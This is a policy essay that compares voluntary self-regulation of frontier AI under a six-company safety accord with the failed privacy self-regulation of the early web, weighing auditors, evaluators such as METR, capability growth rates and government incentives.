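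The companies' position has changed most since the online privacy debate. Advertisers and retailers fought the FTC's proposal and paid to promote alternatives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now says that American companies should slow the most advanced AI under strong regulation, and that he would accept a verifiable pause if it included China. In early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure people "remain in control of the future". Brockman had also been one of the largest donors to the super PAC network that wants light regulation, so a general request for rules is weak evidence of which rules a company would accept.

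For that reason, the years since 2018 may be a better comparison than 2000. Over those years, most large companies have wanted a federal privacy law, most voters would probably have welcomed one, and both parties have written bills. Those bills have repeatedly failed over whether federal law should override state laws, the question that now divides Trahan and Obernolte.

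## How is frontier AI unlike the early web?

Congress may stall on AI as it did on privacy, but frontier AI differs from the early web in ways that could change how self-regulation turns out. Some differences make the companies' promises more likely to work, some make them less likely to work, and several have both effects.

### Fewer companies, larger accidents

The World Privacy Forum argued in 2011 that nobody could measure how much of the web a privacy code covered, because nobody knew how many companies there were. Any list of internet advertisers would go out of date almost immediately. The FTC also lacked the staff to police hundreds or thousands of companies.

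Neither problem applies to frontier AI. Six companies signed the Accord, anyone can name the large developers that did not, and a regulator could assign a team to each. This is AI's clearest advantage over the early web, and it makes self-regulation more likely to work.

The advantage of having few companies may shrink as training gets cheaper, because more companies will be able to build models with the abilities that worry people today, and a code for six leaders would not cover them. Having few companies also gives each one more influence. Kannan Srinivasan, a business professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in Digiday's *Lessons for AI from the ad-tech era* that Google, Facebook and Microsoft had dominated digital advertising and were now racing to build the largest AI models.

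The harms differ too. People rarely found out which website had sold their addresses, so bad conduct caused few scandals. An AI accident can be sudden and easy to trace. Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face break-in within days, and more events like it would make a law more likely.

Waiting for an accident is a poor plan, though, if the first serious one could be enormous. OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. If a company of that size caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay at most about a seventh of that, even if courts held it fully liable. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore take too little care to prevent disasters that cost more than it is worth.

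Many AI harms look more like the privacy harms of the early web. The delusions and dangerous medical advice alleged in the states' October lawsuits against OpenAI would have harmed people one at a time. For these harms, the history of online privacy is a better guide than the history of nuclear accidents.

### What outsiders can test

On the early web, anyone could read a company's privacy policy, but hardly anyone could see what the company did with the data it collected. Outsiders can test a released AI model themselves, but not one that a company uses only internally, and even evaluators with good access have trouble reporting what they find.

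METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that the pace may have doubled. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them.

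METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

METR was far more open than the privacy seal programs, because it told readers what was missing. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, much as website visitors had to trust a seal. AI companies have a plausible reason to withhold the evidence that outsiders need most, and this difference from the early web makes self-regulation more likely to fail.

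### A government that wants the product

In 1997 the Clinton administration wanted online commerce to grow, but it did not regard shopping websites as a national security issue. The director of national intelligence chairs the Trump administration's AI task force, and Stan reports that the head of the White House science office also attended the December meeting with the companies. The government is a customer as well. Basu reports that on the morning of the Accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services, and promised not to "stifle" the technology.

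Security agencies can examine AI companies more closely than the FTC ever examined websites, and a large customer can refuse to buy a model it considers unsafe. But the government wants the most capable models for itself, which gives it a reason not to delay them, and it may keep what it learns secret. It probably benefits from closer confidential supervision and weaker public rules.

In the 1990s, foreign pressure came mostly from Europe and led American companies to promise more privacy protection. Rivalry with China now strengthens the case against slowing down, because AI companies can argue that restraint at home would help a competitor abroad. Rost describes the same problem between companies. When one weakens its safety standards, the others have a commercial incentive to follow.

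Rivalry can also support some kinds of restraint. One of the two most successful cases in Loke's study of self-governance began in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. Journals and the National Academy of Sciences helped by withholding sensitive papers. Fear of a rival may encourage AI companies to protect their model weights, but it won't encourage them to pause.

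China has voluntary promises too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance published in 2024. But if companies in both countries only make promises, neither side has much reason to rely on the other's.

### Warnings from the companies, and law from Europe

Internet companies in the 1990s said their services were safe enough and that rules would slow them down. By contrast, Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", even as it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Miller, Dario Amodei was saying by late 2024 that governments would need to require safety tests within a year or so.

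These statements make a law more likely, because a company that warns of catastrophe can't easily argue that no law is needed. But making them is less of a sacrifice than it seems, because they also help protect the company. A company selling shares can be sued if it leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus. According to Miller, David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta and later helped California legislators draft AI bills, told a Senate committee in 2024 that people should be sceptical when chief executives ask for regulation. He had seen the industry water down or kill bills it disliked.

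Binding European law helps Americans more with frontier AI than it did with the early web. In their survey of voluntary approaches, Wang and colleagues single out the EU's AI Act as the clear exception. Safe Harbor, the earlier arrangement for European data, let companies treat Europeans' records better than Americans'. It is harder to limit protections to Europeans with an AI model. If a company tests a model or secures its weights to satisfy European law, Americans benefit too. But a company could release a different model in Europe, or none.

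### Speed in numbers

The FTC took five years, from 1995 to 2000, to ask Congress for a general online privacy law. AI has been changing much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that AI's "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

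If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 during a delay of *t* months. METR (2026) found a longer doubling time of about seven months in its original data from 2019 to 2025, so the table shows both.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, the gap between the FTC's first survey and the next | 10 times | 3 times |
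| 18 months, before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect | 32 times | 6 times |
| 60 months, the FTC's path to its recommendation | About 100,000 times | About 380 times |

The first two rows matter more than the last because they show how far models could advance during an ordinary bureaucratic delay. The last row is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last another five years.

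The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the time horizons themselves were much less certain.

It is harder to know what the trend means for ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

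Models are also weaker at some of the work that oversight requires. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The newest models had improved to "borderline above the bar", from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If this gap persists, AI's abilities will grow faster than its ability to help check them.

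AI's speed therefore makes the FTC's approach riskier. But the agency spent most of its five years giving companies more time, which is the part an AI regulator could most easily cut. Measuring was much quicker. In 2000, FTC staff collected their data in February and March and reported in May.

### What one history can prove

Critics of self-regulation often cite online privacy because it went badly, and defenders often cite early aviation because it went well. Choosing cases by their outcome, called selection, can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause.

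We can't tell from failures alone whether self-regulation fails because companies pay their own checkers. Suppose twenty industries tried self-regulation and it failed in eight. If companies paid their own checkers in six of the eight failures and nine of the twelve successes, the failure rate would be 6 in 15 where they paid and 2 in 5 where they didn't, which is 40% either way. The nuclear industry pays for INPO, so industry funding alone can't explain why the privacy seals failed.

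The World Privacy Forum's 2011 history of privacy self-regulation avoided the worst of selection bias by reviewing the leading programs begun between 1997 and 2007, regardless of how they turned out. It found that most had failed in at least one important way. The bias enters mainly when someone chooses privacy, from all the cases of industry self-regulation, as the model for AI.

Loke tried to choose cases more systematically. He collected twenty examples of self-governance, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them by features such as whether private groups led the effort and whether the risk fell on other people. He then studied six that resembled AI and had enough information available. Because he searched only for attempts at self-governance, his cases can't show how often industries don't attempt it. He also warned that several cases came from biotechnology and that he was wary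 of inferring causes from a sequence of events.

One history is therefore a weak basis for predicting an outcome, such as whether AI self-regulation will fail, because that requires knowing how often similar arrangements fail. It is more useful for identifying mechanisms. For example, the seal programs competed for business from the companies they were supposed to check, which rewarded leniency. Anyone can check whether AI auditors face the same incentives.

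The privacy record is useful because it allows comparisons, such as between TRUSTe and the stricter BBBOnLine, or between the industry's do-not-call list and the government's. However, these cases come from one country and mostly one period. A mechanism can also be present without determining the outcome. For example, a strong regulator and insurer offset any pressure on INPO to be lenient.

### Other lessons and other comparisons

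Samuel Levine, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, drew the comparison with AI most directly. HBW Insight's *FTC On AI And Consumer Vulnerabilities* quotes him saying "self-regulation around digital privacy is not working" and that regulators needed to learn from these mistakes. Mozilla's Griffin made a similar argument about the first White House commitments.

Levine (2024) explained in *Toward a Safer, Freer, and Fairer Digital Economy* why the notice-and-choice standard lasted. Before the dot-com crash, he said, the largest sites earned money from subscriptions and simple banner advertisements. Afterwards companies needed new revenue and began using people's behaviour to target advertising, while the government left their incentives alone. This account fits AOL better than DoubleClick, which was already tracking people across thousands of sites before the crash. But it is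 a useful warning for AI, because rules become harder to impose once companies depend on revenue the rules would reduce.

Levine's preferred comparison was consumer credit. In the 1950s and 1960s, sellers put clauses in credit contracts that left buyers owing money to a lender even if the sale was a fraud. In 1975 the FTC issued its Holder Rule, which let borrowers raise the seller's misconduct against whoever held the loan. This gave lenders a reason to check the sellers they dealt with. Industry had predicted disaster, but lending continued. The example shows that binding rules can work where disclosure had failed. But it is a selected case, and the FTC understood sales fraud much better than anyone yet understands AI risk.

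In *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, preferred aviation as a model for AI. Airlines send incident reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which shares them anonymously, so companies have less to fear from reporting. Frank contrasted this with a federal program for sharing information about cyberattacks. Many businesses joined it, but few used it to share anything valuable. He concluded that good-faith efforts by AI companies should not rule out binding requirements.

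BBB National Programs' *Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) argued instead that industry standards should be part of AI governance "from the very start". The organisation runs self-regulation programs, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It is right that government rules often draw on industry practice, but that doesn't show that industry practice is enough.

Others worry that an early law would lock in the wrong standard. Levine recalled that Commissioner Swindle had called in 1999 for a three-year moratorium on online privacy regulation. The worry is stronger for AI because tests for AI systems are immature. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, notes that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but can quickly become outdated. It recommends starting with principles and close supervision, then adding detailed rules as regulators learn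 more.

The privacy record supports both sides of this argument. The 1998 children's privacy law protected only children under 13, and that limit has lasted. But waiting didn't prevent a weak standard for adults, since companies and regulators built one around notice and choice without a general law. A better safeguard is probably a law that an agency can update, as New York's RAISE Act allows.

### The conditions applied to AI

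Self-regulation has worked best in industries that met several conditions. Frontier AI does not yet fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting threat of something worse | Three federal bills and new state laws, but no deadline in Congress | Partly |
| Few companies, with none left outside | Six signed the Accord; Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers did not | Partly |
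| Harm that comes back to the companies | Lawsuits and lost trust, but not the full cost of a catastrophe | Partly |
| Inspectors who see conduct and can make it costly | Auditors chosen by the companies, with no power to penalise them | No |
| An expert checking body that does no lobbying | Skilled evaluators, but no single body with guaranteed access | Partly |
| Gatekeepers who can refuse a company | The government could refuse to buy unsafe models, but the Accord does not require it to | Not yet |

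The threat of a law may be stronger than the first row suggests. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. But an administration that prefers voluntary arrangements can drop the idea once public attention moves on.

The lack of inspectors is the most serious gap, because companies that fear a law can satisfy the public with good paperwork if nobody examines their conduct. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about governing AI models while they are running. It compares four ways of organising this governance and rates self-regulation the weakest. Self-regulation would completely block three of the twenty measures in the paper, because they need a verifier that outsiders trust. The ratings assume no independent certifier, so the Accord's auditors could change the result if the companies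 gave them enough access and independence to earn that trust.
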